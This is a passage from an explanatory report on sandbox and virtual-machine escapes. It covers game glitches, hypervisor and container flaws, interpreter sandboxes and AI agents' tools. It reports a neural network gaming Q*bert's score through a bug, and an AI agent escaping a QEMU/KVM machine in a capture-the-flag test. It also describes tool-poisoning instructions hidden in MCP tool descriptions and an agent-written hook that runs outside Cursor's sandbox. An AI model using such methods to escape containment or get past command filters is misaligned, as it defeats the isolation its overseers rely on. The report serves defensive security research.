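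The original *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) took even longer to break. Progress began after a casual player posted a clip of a crash in its Japanese sequel. GamesRadar+ reports that the clip attracted little notice for several weeks, until speedrunners realised that the crash might allow code execution. It did, and they wondered whether the first game had the same weakness. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) reported that they had succeeded in the first game too.

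threecreepio, one of the people who found the method, had been confident that it was impossible and spent most of 2025 running into dead ends. The group worked on the disk version of the game, which runs from memory that the game can overwrite. The villain Bowser takes up two slots in the list of enemies. If only one slot is free, the game searches past the end of the list for the second and overwrites the first zero it finds.

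No enemy seemed able to fill the other slots at the right moment. The group then remembered that after a player finishes the game once, enemies called Goombas become Buzzy Beetles, which turn towards the player on landing. With a beetle in place, Bowser's arrival overwrites the number that records what Mario is doing, such as jumping or climbing. The processor then jumps into the graphics chip's registers, where the one useful instruction it runs depends on the height of a nearby squid.

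Most of the available instructions were useless. But if the player is Mario's brother Luigi, one of them lands a byte further on and changes the code that handles power-ups. After that, a mushroom rising from a block sends the processor to the controller data. None of these oddities does much on its own, and a reviewer who assessed them one at a time could reasonably have dismissed each one. They became dangerous in combination, and experts took months to find that combination.

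### How players search, and what makes it easier for them

Tool-assisted players depend on save states. An emulator can store the console's entire state at any moment and restore it later, so a failed attempt wastes little time and the next one starts from identical conditions. If a trick needs five steps in a row and each works once in 100 tries, a player who has to start again after every failure would need about 10 billion attempts on average, while one who can save after each success would need about 500.

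Save states also let players search systematically. In the *Super Mario Bros.* project, a player called OnehundredthCoin stopped the game just before the processor read the byte that the squid controls. He tried all 256 values and found about 20 that might be useful. McIntyre wrote programs that started from a saved moment in *Pokémon Yellow* and tried different button presses until they got the result he wanted.

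Recording software counts re-recordings, the times an author returns to an earlier point and records new input from there. The count gives a rough idea of the effort behind a run. The largest count below comes from *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), for a showcase of code execution that lasts more than two and a half hours.

| Run | Length | Re-recordings | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
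| *Super Mario World*, April 2013 (Masterjun) | 1:39.74 | 45,875 | A new route to the credits that works on a console |
| *Super Mario World*, January 2014 (Masterjun) | 2:25.19 | 7,536 | The live demonstration, whose first 100 seconds or so come from the 2013 run |
| *Super Mario World*, June 2019 (Doomsday31415 and colleagues) | 0:41.68 | 23,139 | An improvement of eight frames on an earlier run |
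| *Ocarina of Time* (TASVideos) | 6:37.33 | 9,432 | About 20,000 by the author's own estimate, since he reused input from an earlier run |
| *Super Mario World*, July 2026 (IgorOliveira66X) | 2:42:26 | 74,172 | A long showcase |

The counts don't measure how hard a flaw was to find. Much of the work in 2019 went into saving about an eighth of a second with a trick that was already known. The counts also leave out time spent reading code and discussing ideas, which took up most of the year before the *Super Mario Bros.* discovery.

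Players have other advantages that someone attacking a live system usually lacks. They can read every byte of the console's memory, and the *Pokémon Red* team also had a complete reconstruction of the game's code. Nobody watches for suspicious behaviour or shuts the game down after a crash. Nintendo can't repair a cartridge it sold decades ago, so a flaw still works even if it takes 20 years to find. By contrast, the operator of an online service can notice repeated crashes and install an update before the attacker succeeds.

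Small differences between systems can also stop an exploit from working. The *Ocarina of Time* run needed the first release of the game, because its arrangement of memory doesn't work on later ones. The *Super Mario Bros.* trick depends on how two chips line up when the console is switched on, and it can't work on many older consoles. The group got it to work on real hardware at least three times, but not reliably.

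Some of these advantages also exist outside games. Anyone can run a private copy of a widely used program, pause it, inspect its memory and retry an attack thousands of times before trying it on the real target. SethBling prepared in much the same way. According to a commenter on Hackaday's article, he wrote an emulator script that showed where each object had to go, memorised the positions, and then performed the trick on a console without the script.

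### A bug found by blind search

People supplied the ideas in all these cases, even when software did some of the searching. An experiment in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) showed how much a program could find without understanding the game's code. The experiment used evolution strategies, a method that dates from the 1970s, to train neural networks to play eight Atari games.

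Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, took in the picture on the screen and chose joystick movements. In each round, the researchers' program made 798 copies of a network with small random changes, played a game with each copy, and combined the 50 best scorers into the starting point for the next round. A training run used 400 processors for ten hours. The program had no information about the games' inner workings, and the only measure of success was the score.

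In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour. One network found a loophole in the scoring that needed no software fault: it jumped off the edge so that an enemy would follow it and die. This earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the network repeated the move indefinitely.

Another network found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in a seemingly random order. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. The network hadn't written a program or reached anything outside the game, so this was neither code execution nor an escape. It found the bug without being asked to look for one, because bugs can produce points.

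The network could not use the bug reliably. The researchers tested it 30 times, with slightly different openings, and it scored low in 22 of those games. Its average was still 263,242 points, while the other two networks trained in the same way averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

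## Case histories from virtual machines and containers

The team that broke out of *Pokémon Red* reached the Super Nintendo through commands that the adapter accepted from any Game Boy game. A virtual machine has a similar link to its host. The operating system inside it is designed to use a disk, a screen and a network card, so the hypervisor has to imitate them. On many Linux servers, KVM and QEMU share the hypervisor's work. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, manages the guest's memory and processor use. QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, imitates most of the devices.

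To send a network packet, the guest writes it into its own memory and gives the card the packet's address and length. A real card handles these numbers in its own circuits, but an imitated card is host software that reads them and copies the packet. If the software doesn't check the length, a false value can make it read or overwrite host memory unrelated to the packet. People who rent a virtual machine usually control its operating system, so they can replace the normal driver with one that supplies any numbers they like. All the host code that processes such numbers is part of the hypervisor's attack surface.

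### Displays, floppy disks and network cards

The Pwnie Awards' *The 2009 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege Escalation Bug* said escapes from virtual machines were "like unicorns" because most people had heard of them but never seen one. The nominee was Cloudburst, an escape from VMware's products. Kortchinsky (2009) describes in *Cloudburst* how he audited the products for a way to run code on the host and found one in the virtual display adapter. A display adapter copies rectangles of pixels from one part of the picture to another. The guest chose the rectangles, and VMware's code did not properly check that they lay inside the picture's memory. The exploit worked reliably even on hosts that randomized their memory layout and prevented data from running as code.

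*CVE-2009-1244 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists affected versions of seven VMware products for desktops and data centres. VMware issued a patch in April 2009. Kortchinsky's employer, Immunity, then added the exploit to its commercial tool for testing companies' defences, as Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas* reported.

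The next famous case, VENOM, involved QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller, a device that hardly anyone used. The controller stored incoming commands in a fixed-size buffer and relied on each command to reset the buffer when it finished, but two commands did not always do so. In *VENOM Vulnerability Details*, Jason Geffner of the security firm CrowdStrike explains that a guest could use the resulting overflow to run code on the host. Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack* dates the flaw to 2004, when QEMU's developers added the controller. CrowdStrike notified vendors in late April 2015, and the vendors released patches on May 13, according to eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*.

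The VENOM vulnerability affected products that used QEMU's floppy controller, such as KVM and Xen, but not the hypervisors of VMware or Microsoft. Infosec Institute therefore exaggerated when it wrote that VENOM let an attacker compromise any virtualization platform. Switching off the floppy drive did not always protect a system, because a separate bug in some products kept the controller's code running.

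Cloudburst and VENOM both start with an attacker who already controls the guest, but at the 2017 Pwn2Own hacking contest, a team from 360 Security started from a web page. It reached the host by using one flaw each in Microsoft's Edge browser, the guest's Windows kernel and VMware Workstation. According to the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (2017), the demonstration took 90 seconds and earned the team $105,000. The VMware flaw was that the program used a buffer before putting anything in it, while it still held old data. SecurityWeek reported that a team from Tencent earned another $100,000 for an escape that also used a flaw of this sort. VMware patched both teams' flaws before the end of March.

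Criminals and spies don't publish their escapes, so the best evidence that they use them comes from attacks that others happened to discover. On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had reported and that attackers were already exploiting. The most serious was in a channel through which guests exchange data with the host. VMware's code checked a value and used it a moment later, but the guest could change it in between. This let an attacker who controlled a guest run code in the host process responsible for that guest. Another flaw helped attackers get from that process into the hypervisor's core, and the third leaked memory.

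Broadcom named no victims. The security firm Huntress later analysed a set of escape tools from an intrusion in December 2025. The tools probably used these three flaws, and dates in their file paths suggest that developers were working on them by February 2024, a year before the patch.

### The same network card, three times

ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for data centres, runs directly on the hardware rather than on an ordinary operating system. In May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore firm STAR Labs became the first person to break it at Pwn2Own, winning $150,000 at the Berlin event. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* calls this "a first in Pwn2Own history".

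The flaw was in VMXNET3, a virtual network card. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026), the card's code did not properly check data from the guest before using it to calculate how much memory to reserve. The result could exceed the largest number the program could store and wrap round to a wrong value, much as the item count in *Pokémon* wrapped from 0 to 255. Broadcom released a fix in July 2025. Its advisory, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, listed no workaround, but machines with a different virtual network card were not at risk.

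A year later Nguyen returned to Berlin and broke ESXi through the same card. This time a missing check let the guest make the host write past the end of an array, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). He also ran code in another tenant's machine. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports a prize of $200,000. Under terms that VMware (2026) published before the contest, $150,000 of this was for the escape and $50,000 was a bonus. Broadcom rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 in *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026). The fix appeared on July 29, 74 days after the demonstration.

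In September 2026 the Zero Day Initiative's *VMware Workstation VMXNET3 TSO Segmentation Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw in VMware's code for this card, this time in the desktop product and found by someone else. It was again an overflow in a calculation made before reserving memory. VMware's engineers had good reason to examine the card closely after the first contest, and the second and third flaws show how difficult it is to find every missing check in a device that must accept complicated requests.

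### KVM and the kernel beneath it

Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, published what he believed was the first account of a breakout from KVM that did not rely on a program that imitates devices, such as QEMU. The flaw was in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. KVM checked the guest's settings and then read them again from memory that the guest could still alter, the same kind of mistake that later affected VMware. The maintainers fixed the KVM flaw in March 2021, after it had been in the kernel for only about five months. Wilhelm pointed out that almost every large cloud provider except Microsoft's Azure ran on KVM.

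Google's kvmCTF programme offers rewards for escaping a virtual machine. Researchers book time on a guest that runs alone on a physical server and try to attack the host, and they must use a zero-day vulnerability (Google, 2024). SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape* gives the top reward as $250,000.

Google paid $250,000 for a flaw called Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found that KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, could keep using a record of a guest's memory after freeing that record. This use-after-free, the same kind of bug as the rock glitch in *Ocarina of Time*, had been in the kernel for 16 years. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes it as the first known KVM exploit to work on both Intel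 and AMD processors. If a public cloud provider allowed nested virtualization, someone who rented one virtual machine could have crashed the server or taken over every other virtual machine on it.

The kernel's maintainers merged a fix on June 19, 2026. Ubuntu told users that the host's kernel needed the fix, so cloud customers depended on their provider to install it. By the time the flaw became public in July, someone had released a demonstration that crashed a host, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks.

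The next KVM flaw came from a 2022 security patch. The maintainers were fixing a different problem in nested virtualization on AMD processors, but their change failed to restore one pointer when a nested machine stopped in a certain way. The processor uses this pointer to find the table that translates a guest's memory addresses into the host's, which keeps the guest inside its own memory. When the pointer wasn't restored, it pointed to memory that the kernel had released for other uses. Oren Yomtov of the firm Terra Security found the mistake almost four years later.

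He tested it on a live server of the cloud provider DigitalOcean. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that his team could read roughly 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which on a shared server can include other customers' data. The team also managed to write to the host's kernel, but tried this only on its own machine. The maintainers merged a fix on November 2, and DigitalOcean updated its servers without interrupting customers. Many other providers were never at risk, because they did not enable nested virtualization on AMD.

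Specialists still disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. The Linux kernel's own security team rated it 8.8 out of 10, with a high risk to confidential data. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and assumed it could only disrupt service, which seems to conflict with the 127 gigabytes of readable memory.

In October 2026 another escape avoided both KVM and the imitated devices. The cloud company Vercel had offered prizes totalling $1 million to anyone who could break its sandbox, which runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine called Firecracker. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that his team at the security firm pwn.ai found its first lead within three days. The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code. With each packet, a guest sends the location of the packet's checksum, a number used to detect damage. The host trusted this location after it had validated the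 packet's header, which could make it overwrite the header.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that each packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory back to the guest, so leaking a gigabyte would take about 31 million packets. Yibelo showed the leak on Vercel's live service, but he crashed a host and ran code on a host only in his own laboratory. Vercel said that no entry in its challenge had exposed a customer's files or secrets. A Red Hat engineer added the missing check in five places and described the change as partial because the kernel should also examine such packets more fully when they arrive.

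### Hypervisor flaws found with AI

Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine. People chose the direction, challenged the model's findings and tested the promising ones on real systems. Other AI-assisted searches have needed less direction. In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, researchers asked Claude to audit QEMU for an escape that would work on a Mac, and after a few more prompts it found one in the virtual graphics device. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw found by AI gives some ordinary users full control of their machine, and that in certain set-ups a guest can use it to take over QEMU on the host.

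*Escaping the Guest*, by the security firm Cyera, describes a similar search of VirtualBox, another hypervisor. Cyera reports that its own fine-tuned language models found a flaw in the virtual display that standard tools had missed and that unmodified models lacked the context to find. The demonstration crashed the hypervisor but did not achieve an escape.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an AI agent attacking a virtual machine. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a researcher at the security firm had GPT 5.6-Cyber try to break out of a QEMU and KVM machine and read a file on his Linux computer. The post lists three escapes, though the first attempt only froze the host. The agent had built its own exploit for Januscape, a vulnerability made public a few weeks earlier.

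After the researcher updated the kernel, the agent escaped through a library that gives virtual machines their network connection. It combined a flaw that had been disclosed but not fixed in his version of Linux with one that the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. The researcher then rebuilt the library and QEMU from the latest source code and removed the features he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, while the researcher mainly restarted the computer when it froze. After several approaches failed, the agent escaped again using four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

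This was one desktop machine running an older Linux release, and its owner had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent found attacks on those flaws too unreliable, so its final escape did not depend on that setting. It benefited more from being able to crash the host repeatedly and try again. The agent also found flaws it could not use. One needed a display, which this virtual machine lacked, and AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, blocked another route through the printing service.

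### Containers: runc and the shared kernel

A container shares the host's kernel instead of running on emulated hardware, so its weak points are that kernel and the software that sets the container up. Docker and Kubernetes normally use a small program called runc for the setup. It runs with full privileges on the host, and the environment it prepares may contain hostile files.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers fixed a flaw found by the researchers Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski. When runc entered a malicious container, the container could overwrite runc's own file on the host, which the maintainers had assumed was impossible. The next time the host used runc, it would run the altered version with full privileges. The fix makes runc work from a protected copy of itself.

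In 2021, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Microsoft's Azure Container Instances still used a 2016 version of runc, which lacked the patch. The researchers used the 2019 flaw to escape their container and then gained control of a cluster that ran other customers' containers. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no sign that anyone had used the method to reach customers' data.

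Rory McNamara of the security firm Snyk found the next major flaw, which the maintainers fixed in January 2024. While preparing a container, runc opened a directory on the host and did not close it in time. A malicious container could start in that directory and then read and change the host's files. In November 2025 the maintainers fixed three more flaws. runc hides sensitive system files by placing harmless ones over them, but it did so without checking that the harmless files were genuine. Someone who could start containers with custom settings could swap a file at the right moment and make runc expose the kernel's controls or write to them. Researchers including Lei Wang, Li Fubang and runc's own maintainer Aleksa Sarai reported the three flaws, and there were no known attacks at the time.

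Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose them even if runc has no bugs. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw from 2026, let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. E2B, which sells sandboxes based on virtual machines and so has an interest in the comparison, explains that a change made from one container reached every other tenant through the shared kernel, while the file on disk looked untouched. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would give an attacker control of the guest's own kernel, but they would still have to get through the hypervisor.

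Such kernel flaws have become cheap to find. In one run described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, agents found 948 Linux flaws that let a user gain greater privileges, and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Not all of the flaws would work from inside a container, because a well-configured container can't make many of the system calls they may need. But one that does work is usually enough to escape. Hypervisors don't have this problem on the same scale, because a guest can reach much less code.

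### How representative the published escapes are

Many of the flaws survived for years in widely used and openly available code. The table lists those with a known starting date.

| Flaw | In the software since | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VENOM (QEMU) | 2004 | May 2015 |
| Overwriting of runc | The first versions, about 2015 | February 2019 |
| KVM flaw found by Wilhelm | October 2020 | March 2021 |
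| Directory left open by runc | February 2021 | January 2024 |
| Two of the three runc flaws of 2025 | The first versions, about 2015 | November 2025 |
| Januscape (KVM) | 2010 | June 2026 |
| KVM flaw found by Yomtov | Late 2022 | November 2026 |

These cases are a biased sample because researchers write about the escapes that work and rarely about the months they spent on a hypervisor without finding anything. Contests record some failures, such as that of another entrant in 2026 who could not get an ESXi exploit working in the time allowed. But contests also steer researchers towards certain products. VMware Workstation was no longer a target in 2026, so the lack of a Workstation escape at that year's event is not evidence either way about its security.

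Attackers have reason to keep escapes secret because a flaw loses its value once the maker knows about it, so it is hard to tell how many escapes go unseen. *The Hacker News* found no reports of attacks using the KVM flaw that exposed DigitalOcean's memory, but it also found no guidance on how to detect a past attack.

Prizes give a rough idea of what an escape is worth. The 2017 chain earned $105,000, the ESXi escapes $150,000 and $200,000, and Januscape $250,000. Sponsors set these amounts, so they don't measure the finder's costs, and a government or criminal buyer may pay more. They suggest that skilled people don't find such flaws often. If agents like the one at Trail of Bits can regularly find them in half a day, today's prizes will be far above the cost of finding one.

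The strongest evidence that escapes are rare comes from ordinary use. Cloud providers rent machines to anyone with a payment card, and customers run any software they like on them with full privileges. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker supported services handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. Yet the published reports on Januscape, PwnEscape and the later KVM flaw include no known attack on a cloud customer. The average tenant, though, has no interest in attacking the host, and criminals usually have easier methods, such as stolen passwords. This record is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent that spends all its time looking for a way out.

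### Firecracker and gVisor

Amazon released Firecracker in 2018 for customers who need many small, short-lived virtual machines. Its designers left out most of the hardware that QEMU imitates. A guest gets a network card, a disk, a channel to the host, a simple text console and just enough of a keyboard controller to shut the machine down. It has no display or floppy drive, so flaws like Cloudburst and VENOM cannot occur. Amazon's engineers counted about 50,000 lines of code in Firecracker and more than 1.4 million in QEMU. They wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and each copy runs as a process with few privileges on the host. An attacker who took over the imitated network card would still have to break out of that process.

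Trail of Bits also tested its agent on Firecracker. The agent froze the host through Linux kernel flaws that the maintainers had already fixed in newer versions, but it did not escape, though the post's author thought it might have with more time. One trial can't establish how much safer Firecracker is, but the result fits with what its designers removed. They could not remove KVM or the host's networking code, and PwnEscape came through the networking code. Yibelo found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm.

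Google's gVisor keeps the convenience of a container but handles most system calls in its own kernel, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. This kernel can make only a limited set of requests to the host's Linux kernel, so an attacker can't reach a flaw in a rarely used part of Linux if gVisor never calls that part. An attacker would normally need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the host.

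gVisor slows programs down, especially those that make many system calls, and it lacks Linux features that some programs need. Firecracker runs a normal Linux kernel in the guest, which avoids most compatibility problems, but each sandbox needs memory for that kernel, and the host must support hardware virtualization. Either is a stronger boundary against hostile code than an ordinary container. Neither replaces a network filter, and Vercel noted when it announced its challenge that an agent needs only one overlooked network path to get out.

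## Security reports on interpreters and agent tools

Programmers have also tried to confine code without a virtual machine, by running it in the same process as a trusted program and removing the language functions that look dangerous. Code confined this way starts faster than a virtual machine and can exchange data directly with the trusted program, which suits a website that runs customers' formulas or an application that accepts plug-ins. However, this method has failed repeatedly since the early 2000s.

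In Python, JavaScript and similar languages, objects such as lists and error messages carry references to other objects, for example to the function that created them, and code can follow these references from one object to the next. Removing the function that opens files therefore blocks only one way of reaching them. The restriction fails if the confined code can follow references from any object it can use to one that can open files, however many steps that takes.

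In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent describes a simple escape from his own software. SCI is an interpreter for the language Clojure that lets confined code use only approved functions. One of these reads an item from an array, but when SCI runs on JavaScript, it can also read any property of any object. Confined code could start with a piece of text, follow its references, and reach a function that runs any JavaScript it receives. Borkent learned of the problem from a report about a diagram-drawing tool that used SCI.

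### Designs that their makers withdrew

Python once came with two modules for confining code. Rexec ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions, and Bastion wrapped an object so that confined code could reach only its approved methods. Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class, which opened more ways out of rexec. Nobody had the time or interest to close them, so Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3, released in 2003, and left them out of Python 3.

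In 2010 a programmer known as Tav challenged Python's core developers to break his small sandbox, and they soon did. Victor Stinner, one of the core developers, thought the idea was worth saving, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox. Three months later someone escaped by altering the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations that could change the table, but he had missed one, which was discovered later. In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) acknowledged that pysandbox was mostly a blacklist, so any omission would be a vulnerability.

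In late 2013, a security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day. One exploited Python's error messages. When Python can't parse a line of code, it prints that line, and an attacker could make it print lines from files the sandbox was supposed to protect. The other used references in an error report to reach the trusted part of the program.

Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, took the error-message flaw as proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside the standard Python interpreter. He had blocked the obvious ways to open a file, but a function with an unrelated purpose still read files. Verifying the sandbox would have meant auditing the whole core of Python, and just two of its directories held more than 126,000 lines of C. The protections also made pysandbox nearly unusable, since confined code couldn't do basic things such as delete an entry from a lookup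 table.

Stinner recommended putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox. The pysandbox project page now carries the advice "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Coghlan (2013), another core developer, replied that he trusted only platform-level mechanisms such as Linux containers, and barely trusted even those. Another programmer later invited attacks on a restricted form of Python, and Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, reported "many issues" and an exploit.

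Java had a more elaborate design called the Security Manager, which for years confined the applets that browsers downloaded. Before a library function did anything sensitive, such as opening a file, it called the Security Manager, which checked that all the code in the chain of calls had permission. An attacker could escape by finding a function that lacked the check or by using trusted code to act for them. Browsers eventually dropped applets, few server programs used the Security Manager, and maintaining it took a lot of work. Java's developers marked it for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025.

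The most recent case is vm2, which confines JavaScript inside Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. It places a proxy, a stand-in that checks every request, in front of each outside object the confined code can use. In May 2023 SeungHyun Lee of the KAIST Hacking Lab reported an escape that the maintainers could not fix without changing the whole design, and they ended the project that summer. In the notice, *Discontinued*, vm2's founder Patrik Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js. Another maintainer said most of the new flaws arose where Node.js intercepted certain calls, which nobody on the project had examined.

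Simek revived vm2 in October 2025 without explaining why, according to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. A critical escape followed within months. Confined code could reach two versions of the same JavaScript function, but vm2 filtered what passed through only one of them.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 vulnerabilities for 2026, against four for 2023. Some are less serious than an escape, such as ways to exceed a time limit or crash the host, and the total depends partly on how hard people looked. But at least eight of the 45 bypass an earlier fix or protection, which is also how pysandbox failed. vm2's maintainers warn in its current documentation that people will probably find new escapes, and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

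### Designs that expect something to fail

A WebAssembly module can use only its own memory and the host functions that the operator gives it, which avoids the search for dangerous functions. Its code can jump only to checked locations. An attacker may still corrupt the memory of a faulty C program compiled to WebAssembly and take over the program, but should not be able to reach the host's memory.

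The operator then has to trust the compiler that turns the module into machine code. In April 2026 the maintainers of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. This doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the maintainers' own team found 11 of the flaws with new tools based on language models.

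The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported that in October Wasmtime's maintainers fixed two more critical compiler flaws, either of which could let a malicious module escape. One affected only ARM64 processors, including machines that had received the April fix for an earlier escape. The maintainers reported no attacks. An attacker would need to get a vulnerable version of Wasmtime to compile their module, which is easy on a service that runs customers' code.

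Wasmtime still has a more encouraging record than vm2. A compiler bug can be serious, but Wasmtime's maintainers can fix it without restricting what a module may do. vm2's maintainers have to reconsider their protections whenever JavaScript or Node.js gains a feature that connects objects in a new way.

The complicated compilers in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, have produced many memory errors, so Google's engineers assume that an attacker will corrupt the memory that holds JavaScript objects. The V8 sandbox keeps these objects in a reserved one-terabyte region of addresses and records references between them as positions within the region. References to anything outside go through a separate table. An altered reference should therefore still lead to something inside the region or already in the table, whereas one altered pointer was enough to reveal a secret in Dullien's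 linked-list program. Chrome also uses the operating system to confine the whole process, so an attacker who gets past the V8 sandbox needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

### An agent's tools as attack surface

Even if the interpreter confines an AI agent's code, the agent can affect things outside the sandbox through its tools. Something outside receives the agent's output and acts on it, usually based on an assumption that was reasonable when only people used the tool.

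| Tool | What acts on the agent's output | What it wrongly takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell (text commands) | The filter that approves commands, and the operating system | The name of a command shows what it will do |
| Code interpreter | The program that hosts the interpreter | Confined code can reach only what the designer listed |
| Browser | Websites where the user is logged in | The user chose every click |
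| Package installer | The package repository, and the installer that runs set-up code | A package with a plausible name is the intended one |
| Files shared with the host | Editors, version-control tools and background services | A person wrote or reviewed the project's files |
| Connectors | Email, databases and other services | A request through an approved connection is one the user wants |
| Stored credentials | Any service that accepts the password or key | Whoever presents the key is entitled to use it |

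Researchers have tested the shell's filters most thoroughly. Many products check an agent's commands against a list of forbidden ones, but a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, an experiment with 1,709 such lists from GitHub. A language model suggested ways around each list, and the researchers tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. These figures don't measure how often agents try to get around the lists.

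Lists of approved commands can fail too. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the firm Pillar Security, that OpenAI's coding agent Codex approved one command because its name suggested that it only read a project's history, but certain options let the command do much more. OpenAI fixed the flaw. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Agent Security Paradox* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, allowed some shell commands even when the user's list of approved commands was empty. These commands could change settings that other programs read later, so an ordinary command that the user did approve could run an attacker's code.

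Another weakness of code interpreters is that many products share the same one. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports sandbox flaws affecting seven products, found through research on Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly.

A web page can change after a browser agent reads it but before the agent clicks. One study in Rashidi's survey found that attackers could exploit this delay across ten open-source browser agents. VMware and KVM had the same kind of flaw. A system called ceLLMate is designed to limit the damage by filtering the browser's network requests instead of its clicks, since an agent can't change anything on a website's server without sending a request.

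A package installer's source of packages can itself become a way out, as it did for OpenAI's agents.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. Each tool has a description that the model reads, and a malicious developer can hide instructions in it, an attack known as tool poisoning. One study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% and conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Another study found that most of seven prominent MCP clients did not check tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

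A flaw in any of an agent's tools can do more harm if the agent also holds credentials. A flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, since fixed, let a malicious project obtain the user's data, including keys for Anthropic's services, before the user had said whether to trust the project. An agent can also keep permissions that it needed only for an earlier part of a job. PORTICO, a proposed system, issues temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as each part is finished.

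### How Cursor ran what its agent had written

Pillar's researchers spent several months looking for sandbox escapes in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

Cohen (2026) explains one of the Cursor findings in *The hook was already in the workspace*. Cursor's agent could freely edit a project's files but was supposed to need the user's approval before running commands on the user's computer. Cursor also supported a Claude Code settings format that lets a project specify "hooks", commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when the agent finishes its turn. The agent could create a settings file containing a hook itself. When its turn ended,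 Cursor read the file and ran the command outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions.

Cursor's developers had treated these settings, which contained commands, as project data. Cohen suspects that developers often protect their own product's settings but assume that supporting another product's format is harmless. He recommends asking the user about each hook, or running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), published in June, gives the flaw a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix.

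Cohen's demonstration only opened the computer's calculator, and his prompt told the agent outright to write the files. It shows that the affected version would run such a command, but not how many agents would write the files after reading hostile text, or whether anyone has attacked a Cursor user this way. Most security reports likewise show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

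The same mistake appeared outside hooks. Cursor's Python extension ran whatever copy of Python it found in the project, even after the agent had modified it. Cursor's support for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, could start a program named in the project's settings. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all contact Docker's background service, which has broad powers over the host and would do work that the agents could not do themselves.

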